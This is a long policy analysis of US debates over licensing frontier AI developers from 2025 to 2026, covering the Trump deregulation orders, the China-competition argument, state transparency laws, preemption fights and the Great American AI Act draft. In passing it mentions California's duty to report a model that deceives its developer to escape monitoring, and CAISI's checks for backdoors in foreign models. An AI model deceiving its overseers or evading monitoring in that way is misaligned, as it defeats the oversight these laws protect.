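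The new laws may still make a license harder to pass. A company can now tell legislators that it already publishes its safety plans and reports incidents, and that they should wait to see how well this works. New York's amendments also show the pressure on states to match one another. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) found that all three states use the same core template, and a state that restored the ban would be the exception. Lawmakers who tried to restore it would also face campaign spending against sponsors like Alex Bores and federal attempts to override state AI laws.

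On the other hand, the three states agree on which models and companies to cover and on what counts as a catastrophic risk, questions that the licensing proposals of 2023 left open. Companies will have to keep records that a licensing agency would need, and state officials will gain some experience in reading them. California's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027. A developer can satisfy the Illinois act by following an equivalent federal standard, but only if that standard also requires independent audits. This gives companies a reason to accept audits in a national law.

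Two California bills deal with the shortage of people who could do this checking. SB 813, introduced by Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, would have had the state approve private organizations to certify AI developers. The original version gave certified developers a defense against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Certification was voluntary, so Heron's developer could have released Heron without it, but would not have had that defense if sued. AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have required AI auditors to enroll with a state agency and follow rules on independence, and would have let the public report misconduct. It resembles the proposal to license auditors instead of AI companies, though enrolling is easier than qualifying for a license.

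None of these laws defines how dangerous a model must be before its developer should keep it off the market. Illinois auditors will check a company's conduct against the act and the company's own framework. If several companies publish frameworks with similar limits, legislators could adopt those limits as a legal standard, and the audits would show whether companies can meet them. If the limits differ widely, or companies loosen them whenever a competitor moves ahead, a licensing agency would have to write its own standard almost from scratch. The first Illinois audits, due in 2028, should give some idea of which is happening.

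## The 2025 turn to deregulation and the argument from competition with China

While California was working on SB 53, the federal government was moving in the opposite direction. In 2025 the Trump administration ended Biden's reporting program and made leading the world in AI the main goal of federal policy. Licensing had already failed in Congress, but the new policy meant that its supporters also had to explain why a license would not help China. Earlier critics had mostly warned about regulatory capture, open models and immature tests.

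### From the revocation to the Action Plan

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation takes up one line of the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which canceled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. The document's opening paragraph criticizes diversity programs, immigration and climate policy but does not mention AI.

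Trump gave his reasons three days later in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance." Officials had to identify agency actions under Biden's order that might conflict with that goal, so that the agencies could suspend, revise or rescind them. They also had 180 days to write an action plan. Commerce had never finished its reporting rule and now had no reason to. The government thus gave up the advance notice of large training runs that a licensing agency would have needed.

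On February 11, Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to discuss "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" (Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He also said the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator, *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*). The Associated Press saw the speech as a sign of a widening three-way rift over the technology (Los Angeles Times, *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*, 2025).

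Vance also repeated the regulatory capture argument. *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit*, posted by lmmx (2025), records him advising governments to ask who benefits when a large incumbent requests a safety rule. He named no company, but OpenAI and Microsoft had made such a request in 2023. He added that some safety concerns remained. In *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praised his vision of "permissionless innovation," which is by definition nearly the opposite of licensing. The speech changed no law, but it made clear to Republicans in Congress that sponsoring a licensing bill would mean opposing their own White House and risking a veto.

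The government kept its testing office. On June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." Yet the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* assigned CAISI to make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for risks involving cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. CAISI would also assess foreign models for problems such as hidden backdoors. FedScoop described the office's primary role as "more or less the same" as before.

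Like the institute it replaced, CAISI had no power to block models. It could ask Heron's developer for early access, but the developer could refuse. *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, points out that CAISI cannot issue regulations, though its findings could prompt another agency to do so.

In July, the White House published its plan. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes a race for "global dominance" and says Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime." Its most important sentence for licensing, in the section on open models, calls the decision whether and how to release a model "fundamentally up to the developer," a decision that a license would transfer to the government.

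The plan still warns that the most powerful systems may soon pose new national security risks, and it asks CAISI to evaluate them "in partnership with frontier AI developers." It also acknowledges that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan*, welcomed the section on evaluations on behalf of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization.

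The administration did not object to mandatory safeguards as such, and it was willing to write binding rules for some of the same dangers. The plan would require federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and calls for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation." If Heron helped someone design a virus, the laboratory supplying the DNA might face stricter federal conditions than Heron's developer. This difference is defensible, since screening orders is simpler than judging a general-purpose model.

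### What the companies requested

The White House invited comments on its AI Action Plan until March 15, 2025, and received more than 10,000. According to the encyclopedia entry *AI Action Plan*, OpenAI asked for federal preemption of state rules, export controls, copyright protections, investment in infrastructure and wider government use of AI. Google wanted reform of energy infrastructure, continued research funding and international rules that favor innovation. Anthropic asked the government to test frontier models for national security risks, strengthen export controls, improve security at AI laboratories and expand energy infrastructure.

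In 2023 Altman had offered to let an agency decide whether OpenAI could operate. In 2025 the company instead proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government in return for relief from state AI laws. Anthropic's request was closer to what a licensing agency would need, since the company wanted the government to have good tests and skilled testers, but Anthropic did not ask for the government to have the power to refuse permission.

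Microsoft was the other company that had proposed licensing. Its president, Brad Smith, appeared at a Senate hearing on May 8, 2025, with Altman and the heads of the chipmaker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* reported that the executives wanted easier rules for building data centers and power plants, protection from a patchwork of state laws, and copyright rules that would let them keep training models. All four supported technical standards from NIST, though Altman said only that they "would be helpful."

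### Altman's reversal

At that hearing, senators asked Altman how requiring prior government approval would affect America's chances of winning the AI race. He called such a requirement "disastrous," though almost exactly two years earlier he had asked the Senate for a licensing agency.

Altman's two statements conflict less than the headlines suggested, because in 2023 he wanted a license for a few very capable systems, whereas the 2025 hearing was about European-style regulation in general. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, said that nobody in the room was proposing "a sort of European-style pre-approval." The European Union's AI Act doesn't make developers of general-purpose models wait for approval before release, so the senators were asking about a stricter system than Europe's. Altman could have called broad approval harmful and still defended a narrow license, but he didn't.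 He said some policy was good, but that "as I've learned more about how the world works" he had become more afraid of rules going too far.

Altman's written testimony had also changed. Goldman (2025) noted in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* that it hardly mentioned AI safety, a subject Altman had raised dozens of times in 2023. Altman told the senators that staying ahead would take "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down."

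### Four explanations for the change

The change of administration best explains the change in federal policy. Republicans had promised in their July 2024 platform to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and Trump did so on his first day in office. He would almost certainly have done it whatever happened in China.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its R1 model that same day. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's best reasoning models on several tests, and DeepSeek published its weights. American investors reacted on January 27, when Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value. Trump called the model a "wake-up call" for American industry. He had signed both January orders by then, so R1 cannot have caused them. But R1 made the policy much easier to defend, because supporters could now point to a specific Chinese competitor. OpenAI cited DeepSeek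 in its March comments as evidence that the American lead was narrowing. Tech Brew observed that even AI safety groups had begun to frame their arguments in terms of national security.

DeepSeek's success is also weak evidence that a license would slow American developers down, because an American company training the same model would not have needed one under Romney's proposal. DeepSeek reported training the base model for R1 with 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Multiplying the two numbers by six, a common approximation, gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or 3 percent of the 10^26 threshold in Biden's order and Romney's proposal. R1 instead showed that a compute threshold can miss capable models.

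Commercial interest explains OpenAI's change better than DeepSeek does, because OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, before the election and the release of R1. By 2025 it had large products to protect and was restructuring to raise more money. Goldman reports that nearly a fifth of its employees worked in sales, and that about half of the staff who had focused on long-term risks had left by the summer of 2024. Marcus, who had vouched for Altman's sincerity at the 2023 hearing, wrote two years later that he probably should not have believed him. He complained that Altman had told senators he had no equity in OpenAI without mentioning an indirect stake through Y Combinator, a startup investor. But Altman may have been sincere in 2023, when OpenAI had less to lose.

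The explanation closest to Altman's own is that his view of the risk changed, but he said only that he had become more worried about bad regulation, not that AI had turned out to be less dangerous. He withdrew his support for licensing while OpenAI's safety reports suggested that one of the dangers he had used to justify it was getting closer. In 2023 he had named help with creating new biological agents as a capability that might trigger a license. In February 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats.

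### The argument from competition with China

Senators and executives usually state the China argument in a sentence or two. Written out in full, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A license would materially slow American developers.
2. America's lead over China in AI is small.
3. Losing the lead would be worse than the dangers a license would reduce.
4. China would not restrain itself if the United States did.
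5. Therefore, the United States should not require a license.

How much a license would slow developers depends on what it covers. Suppose Heron's developer finishes a new model every six months, and an agency takes 90 days to review each one before release. If the developer can train the next model during the review, every release comes three months late, but the releases are still six months apart. If the developer instead has to wait three months for permission before each training run, every cycle takes nine months, and after three years it would have finished four models instead of six. A license to train could therefore do much more damage to American research than a license to release.

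Even the milder delay would hurt American developers. Altman told the senators that if American companies could not build the best products, people would "use a better product made from somebody else." A Chinese company could win customers abroad during those three months, and the American developer would lose revenue and the chance to learn from those customers. But the executives spent much of the hearing on other obstacles, such as electricity and chip shortages, and none of them estimated how much delay a license would add.

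The claim that the lead is small has better evidence. At the hearing, Altman said America was ahead by "not a huge amount of time," and Smith expected the race to remain close. Both had something to gain from alarming the senators, but independent measurements support their view. The best open models, many of them Chinese, trail the best closed ones by roughly four to eight months. CAISI tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and found them behind the American models it compared them with, particularly in software engineering and cybersecurity.

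If American companies had a four-month lead, a 90-day review would leave them only about a month ahead in public releases, which is a serious objection to slow reviews.

### What losing the lead would cost

The claim that losing the lead would be worse than an AI disaster is partly a value judgment. Its strongest form concerns military power. If AI systems begin to speed up AI research, a lead of a few months might grow into an advantage that the other side could never overcome. If China gained that advantage, its government could use it to intimidate neighboring countries and help other governments watch and censor their citizens, and American licensing would not protect anyone from this. On this view, staying ahead would justify even a fairly serious accident at home.

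Much of the political rhetoric about competition with China describes losses far less severe than an engineered epidemic. The Action Plan refers to setting global standards and reaping "broad economic and military benefits." Selling fewer AI subscriptions in countries such as Brazil would hurt American companies, but that harm is commercial. The administration also expects danger from American models, since it asked CAISI to test them.

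The comparison depends on how likely each outcome is as well as how bad it would be. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a license reduced the chance of an AI catastrophe from 2 percent to 1 percent but raised the chance of losing the lead from 20 percent to 25 percent. The license would be worthwhile only if the catastrophe were more than five times as bad as losing the lead. Someone who expects the loser to fall permanently behind may reject the license, while someone who expects America to regain the lead from China after a year will probably accept it. Neither the companies' comments nor the Action Plan includes such a comparison.

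### China's own approval rules

China already restricts its developers through a filing requirement that American critics of licensing rarely mention. Since August 2023, rules issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies have required companies to pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. This category includes most chatbots. Officials test the service and can reject it, so what is usually translated as "filing" works in practice as a license.

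Baidu, a large Chinese internet company, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but had to wait for regulators' approval before opening it to the general public on August 31. By the end of 2024, Chinese authorities had registered 302 generative AI services.

These rules are poor evidence that China would restrain itself over catastrophic risks. A 2024 technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and requires at least 90 percent of sampled answers to be acceptable. The first category of unacceptable content is anything that violates "core socialist values." The system mainly protects the Communist Party from criticism. It also exempts models that a company uses only internally or does not offer to the public in mainland China. A Chinese laboratory could therefore build a model that is very good at designing viruses without applying to anyone under these rules.

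Chinese companies narrowed the gap with American ones while subject to rules requiring approval before release, which is fairly good evidence that such rules need not cripple an industry. The companies might have moved even faster without the rules, and a review of political content is probably quicker than a test for biological weapons risks. Still, senators who argue that competition with China rules out any approval process should account for the progress Chinese companies made under these rules.

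### Chip sales to China

If keeping the lead matters more than almost anything else, one would expect the government to be strict about selling China the hardware it needs to catch up. The Action Plan takes that position, calling it a matter of national security to deny adversaries advanced computing power. But five months later, in December 2025, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

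*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 11, 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. About a quarter were for Tencent (150,000) and Alibaba (75,000), which the Pentagon now classes as Chinese military companies. Neither chipmaker had shipped any of the approved chips by May, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. The approvals had therefore not yet helped Chinese developers, but they show what the administration was willing to allow.

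Officials who favor chip sales to China have argued that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and pay for research at American chipmakers. That may be right, but it means accepting some risk to the American lead for other goals. Supporters of a license want to accept the same kind of risk for public safety. The chip approvals make it harder for this administration to treat any possible loss of speed as a decisive objection to licensing. They do not prove that the lead is unimportant, since a government can be wrong or inconsistent about something that matters.

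The administration has since tightened some controls. On November 16, 2026, Commerce issued an interim rule to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centers. House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defense bill. Politicians who oppose licensing AI models thus already accept that companies need a federal office's permission for exports, and some want that office to refuse more often.

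### A license to protect the lead

Supporters of licensing can also cite competition with China in favor of their position. A developer might spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a frontier model, but the result is a set of files, the model's weights, that a spy could copy. If China stole them, it would close the gap at once, however quickly American companies had worked. A license could require strong security before training began, as *Frontier AI Regulation* suggested in 2023.

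Companies may not invest enough in security on their own, because a developer bears all the expense of guarding its weights and the inconvenience to its engineers, while much of the harm from a theft would fall on the rest of the country. A company that spends less on security can also release its models sooner than a more careful rival. Anthropic asked the White House to help improve laboratory security, and the Action Plan calls for new technical standards for high-security data centers, but mainly for those that the military and intelligence agencies use.

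A license would protect the lead on balance only if the agency issued it quickly enough. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the lead is six months and a theft would reduce it to zero. A license would cut the chance of theft to 10 percent but delay the developer by three months. The expected lead with the license would then be 0.9 × 3, or 2.7 months, so the license would help only if the chance of theft without it were above 55 percent. If the delay were one month instead, the expected lead would be 4.5 months, and the license would help if the chance of theft without it were above 25 percent.

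Better security would not stop every kind of copying. A Chinese company could still distill Heron through ordinary accounts, and it would not need to steal an open-weight model. Congress could also set a security standard and fine developers that fail to meet it, without making anyone wait for permission. One advantage of a license over fines is that an inspector could find a weakness before training began, whereas a fine for a stolen model would come after China already had it.

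## The fight over overriding state AI laws, 2025–2026

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws. Two months later, House Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on state enforcement of AI laws, which would have given that relief to the whole industry. The Senate rejected the plan, and its supporters have since looked for something to offer in return for overriding the states. A federal license could have been part of such a bargain, with companies accepting strict rules for the public's benefit in exchange for a single national standard.

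### The ten-year moratorium

On May 11, 2025, the House Energy and Commerce Committee released its part of the budget bill that became the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The committee proposed a ten-year moratorium on state and local enforcement of "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models," AI systems or automated decision systems, according to the text quoted by Tech Policy Press.

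Congress often overrides state rules by setting a federal rule on the same subject, but the moratorium would have set none. If California had passed a law requiring Heron's developer to publish a safety plan, the state could not have enforced it until 2035, and no federal law would have required a plan. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, defended the moratorium by arguing that AI crosses state borders. "You can't have a patchwork of 50 states," he told the Associated Press in a report carried by Fortune (2025).

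The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. By then its leaders had changed the moratorium to cover state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI that had entered interstate commerce, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. They had also exempted laws that impose criminal penalties. A state could therefore have kept a law that made it a crime to create certain deepfakes, but not one that imposed civil fines on developers for hiding test results.

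In the Senate, the moratorium faced limits on what a reconciliation bill may contain. Moreno himself was unsure that the ban could get through. Ted Cruz, the chair of the Commerce Committee, made the ban a condition on federal money, which is more obviously connected to the budget. His June 5 version added $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays for internet connections in places that lack them. As Reason explained, the government could withhold the new money from states that regulated AI.

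Cruz maintained that the condition applied only to states that chose to take a share of the $500 million. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that it would also let the Commerce Department take back BEAD money it had already committed. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement on her campaign, put the money at stake at $42 billion, 84 times the new funding. A state could have kept its AI laws by forgoing a modest grant on Cruz's reading, but few states could have afforded to keep them on Cantwell's.

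### The 99–1 vote

Large technology companies supported the moratorium. Governors, state attorneys general and advocacy groups from across the political spectrum opposed it, and more than 260 state lawmakers wrote to Congress against it. Axios reported in *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) that some Republican senators thought their own states had valuable AI laws and disliked putting popular internet grants at risk.

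Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried that the moratorium would undermine state laws on children's safety and privacy. She and Cruz agreed to cut it to five years and exempt certain laws. Cantwell called the compromise "Section 230 on steroids," meaning it would shield AI companies from lawsuits even more than Section 230 shields internet platforms. Blackburn then abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in offering an amendment to remove the whole provision. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 early on July 1. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep the moratorium.

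The margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption. Cruz voted to remove his own provision, and other senators who favored preemption had little reason to go on record for a plan that was about to lose. The vote shows that the moratorium lacked support in that form, but it may not show much else.

Blackburn was willing to override the states, but she said they should keep their powers until Congress had passed preemptive laws such as the Kids Online Safety Act and an online privacy framework, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill*. Heron's developer could have complied with both laws and still released Heron without anyone's approval.

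### The defense bill and the December order

In November 2025, Republican lawmakers again circulated language to block enforcement of state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). This time they hoped to add it to the annual defense bill, but Congress left it out.

On December 11, Trump acted without Congress and signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for BEAD's non-deployment funds, the money left over once a state has paid for its broadband networks. Five months earlier, the Senate had voted to remove a similar condition from the budget bill.

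A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, as Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argued within days of the signing. The task force has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law. A conflict would be hard to show for a law like SB 53, California's transparency law, because Congress has passed no frontier AI law. The funding condition is open to challenge because the Senate had voted against withholding broadband money over state AI laws. Under Justice Jackson's approach in the steel seizure case, a state could cite that vote as evidence that Congress did not want the condition, although one chamber's vote on an amendment is not a law.

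### What courts and agencies did next

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reviewed the first year of these efforts. On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The statement would declare laws like Colorado's AI Act, a broad 2024 statute, "impliedly preempted" where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Even a final statement would not bind judges, because courts now decide for themselves what a federal statute means. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, including two Republicans, also objected to the Federal Communications Commission's efforts to override state AI laws.

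Colorado replaced its AI act before any court ruled on the lawsuits that Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had filed over it. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower law based mainly on notices to consumers. The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Polis probably needed little persuading, because he had expressed reservations about the original act when he signed it in 2024.

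Minnesota defended its law more successfully. xAI sued in July over a state ban on AI tools that turn real people's photographs into sexual images. In September a federal judge refused to suspend the ban during the lawsuit, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed. Because xAI had argued that the ban violated the First Amendment, the ruling does little to settle whether federal law overrides state AI laws. As of late November 2026, no court appears to have decided that issue in a task force case.

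The administration had more immediate success in Utah, without using any legal power. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, had sponsored a bill to require large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. In a February 12 letter, the White House told the leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it called "unfixable." Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported that the bill died in the Senate after clearing a House committee without dissent. Such a letter would carry much less weight in a state run by Democrats, such as California.

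### The White House framework of March 2026

Only Congress could override every state's AI laws with any certainty. On March 20, 2026, the White House sent it a legislative framework that sought a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, welcomed the framework's urgency. The Electronic Privacy Information Center called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems."

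The administration and House Republican leaders planned to add preemption to a package of bills on children's online safety, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*, which drew on a Washington Post newsletter. The plan resembled the trade Blackburn had described in 2025. It might have won over senators who cared most about children, but it offered little to anyone worried about engineered viruses. A license would also have been hard to fit into a standard meant to burden companies as little as possible, because making a company wait for permission is one of the heaviest burdens a regulator can impose.

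### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a more substantial trade in a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. They released it for comment before introducing a bill. Two more Republicans and two Democrats in the House supported it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* described it as one of the first bipartisan attempts in Congress to deal with frontier safety and preemption together.

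The draft's main duties apply to "large frontier developers," which have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10^26 operations. As in California, they would have to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new model, and report serious incidents. Each violation could bring a fine of up to $1 million for every day it continues, so if Heron's developer ignored one requirement for 30 days, it could owe up to $30 million. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask a court for an injunction.

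Every large developer would have to hire an independent auditor within a year of enactment and undergo an audit every six months. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, would license the auditors. It could revoke a license if an auditor lost its independence, used obsolete methods or broke the rules. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, plus fees from auditors and large developers. That $300 million, not counting fees, is six times what Romney's 2024 bill authorized for its safety office. CAISI could also pay technical experts more than the normal civil service scale.

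Unlike auditors in Illinois, the federal auditors would also assess whether a company's framework was adequate. If Heron's developer loosened its framework to release a dangerous model, an auditor could report to CAISI that the new framework did not reduce the risk enough, and CAISI could order an extra audit before the next scheduled one.

Heron could still go on sale in the meantime. The summary gives CAISI no power to approve or refuse a model, and it leaves unclear whether an inadequate framework would itself be a violation that a court could act on. The only licenses in the draft are for auditors, much like the proposal in The Conversation to license auditors instead of AI companies.

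In return, Section 121 would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still apply their general laws, hear ordinary lawsuits, and regulate how people use and sell AI. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal version. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* noted that the draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

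A draft federal replacement would have been stricter than California's law in some ways and weaker in others. Developers would have had to report certain incidents before anyone was hurt, but they would not have had to report a model that deceived its developer to escape monitoring, as California's law requires. The draft also exempted developers with revenue of $50 million or less. A well-funded new laboratory with few customers could therefore have trained a model above 10^26 operations with no federal duties under these provisions, and California would have lost the power to enforce its own.

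The new federal duties would also expire after three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). If the first audit took place a year after enactment, each company would undergo only four or five audits before then.

### Objections from both directions

Within hours, the House Democrats' Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy rejected the draft, saying in *House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft* (2026) that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment." Labor and consumer groups opposed it too. Brad Carson, who helped found the Public First network, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would cap state protections rather than set a minimum for them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group he leads, was already running advertisements in Massachusetts to pressure Trahan. Brendan Steinhauser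 of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risks but thought it did not do enough to justify overriding the states.

A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote on June 16 to oppose the three-year freeze. They predicted that the technology industry would "weaponize such a provision in court" to attack other state laws. Their concern was reasonable, because the line between developing a model and using it is hard to draw. If a state prohibited chatbots from encouraging children to harm themselves, the law would appear to regulate a use of AI, which the draft allows. But if Heron's developer could comply only by retraining Heron, the developer's lawyers could argue that the law regulated development. The state might eventually win under the draft's exception for laws on use, but perhaps only after years of litigation.

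Other critics thought the draft too strict. NetChoice, an industry group, generally supported the effort but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime" and to data-sharing rules that might expose trade secrets. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been skeptical of any strict requirements on companies. No one in Roll Call's account of the reaction called for licensing.

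### The case for a single national rule

Companies complain that state laws can conflict with one another. At a panel in December 2026, Schruers cited online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal information they may collect or keep to do so. He added that small businesses suffer most, because they may have to leave a state whose rules they cannot afford to follow. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that a patchwork of state laws could harm American competitiveness at a critical time.

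CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that, or 94 percent, is extra tax revenue he expected from faster AI adoption. That figure depends on how much state laws slow adoption, which Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) pointed out was CCIA's own assumption.

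The patchwork argument is much weaker for frontier models than for AI in general. The laws of California, New York and Illinois are largely alike, and the big companies that must meet their main requirements can afford to file three similar reports. The argument would be stronger if another state passed something like SB 1047, because one large state's ban on releasing a model could affect its release everywhere.

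Opponents of preemption reply that states can respond to new dangers faster than Congress has. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said at the December panel, which Keith (2026) covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. But he thought the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Those risks are also the best argument for a national license. A virus designed with Heron's help in Texas would spread to other states, so each state's safety depends on the weakest rules in the country.

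Butler wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Courts could then set aside any state law that directly conflicted with the federal one, as they already do, without a special clause overriding other state laws. Companies would still have to comply with stricter state rules that did not conflict with federal law, which they hoped to avoid.

### Whether anyone offered a license

The terms on offer changed a great deal in thirteen months:

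| Proposal | State laws overridden | Length | New federal duties for developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Most AI laws | 10 years | None |
| Cruz's Senate version, June 2025 | Most AI laws, in states that took the money | 10 years | None |
| Cruz–Blackburn compromise, June 2025 | The same, with more exemptions | 5 years | None |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically on model development | 3 years | Safety plans, incident reports and audits |

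By 2026, supporters of preemption had accepted that they would have to offer federal safety rules in return. The sponsors' next version, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, kept the emphasis on transparency and audits. In November, Trahan proposed rewriting it to override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed. The talks therefore concerned which disclosures and audits would justify overriding the states, and whether stricter state laws should survive.

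None of these proposals paired preemption with a licensing requirement for developers or their models, and neither did Blackburn's 2025 terms or the White House's request for a light national standard. Before the December panel, Broadband Breakfast asked what the industry might trade and suggested audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Members of Congress may have discussed stronger terms in private.

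The bills that Graham, Warren and Romney sponsored had lapsed by January 2025, four months before the House proposed the moratorium, so the fight over preemption did not defeat licensing. It may have made licensing harder to revive, because safety groups had to put money and political effort into defending state transparency laws. Carson's group, for example, was advertising against one of the few House members trying to write binding federal rules for frontier developers.

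The weakness of the state laws also helps explain why nobody offered a license. A company will accept a federal duty in exchange for preemption only if the duty is less burdensome than the state laws it would escape. Heron's developer already has to publish a framework and report incidents in California, so it might accept similar federal rules, and perhaps audits, to avoid dealing with fifty legislatures. Accepting a license would be foolish, because it would be more burdensome than the state laws. If Newsom had signed SB 1047 in 2024, the company would have faced a possible court order against releasing Heron, and a predictable federal license might have looked more attractive.

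## The June 2026 executive order that ruled out licensing

In March 2026 the White House was still asking Congress for a national AI standard that would burden companies as little as possible. By early May its officials were discussing whether the government should test the most capable models before their public release. They changed course mainly because of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model.

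### Mythos and the first reports of vetting

In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could exploit security flaws in major operating systems and applications without human guidance. A model that finds such flaws easily can help defenders repair software or help criminals attack it. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public and shared it with 50 organizations, which used it to find and fix flaws in their own programs.

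Anthropic then planned to add another 70 organizations, and the White House objected. According to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, officials cited national security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve its existing users and the government. Before Trump signed anything, the government was already trying to influence who got a frontier model, partly to protect its own access as a customer.

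On May 4, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) described a plan to have the Pentagon test the models that federal, state and local governments use. Heron's developer could have avoided such a rule by selling Heron only to customers outside government. The Commerce Department then announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported. Kevin Hassett, one of Trump's economic advisers, compared the planned vetting to drug approval.

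Hassett's comparison to drug approval, which is a form of licensing, suggested that the administration might require a license. But on May 8, Bloomberg Government's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026) reported that the planned order would not require government approval.

### The canceled signing

The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony on May 21, then called it off about three hours beforehand. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

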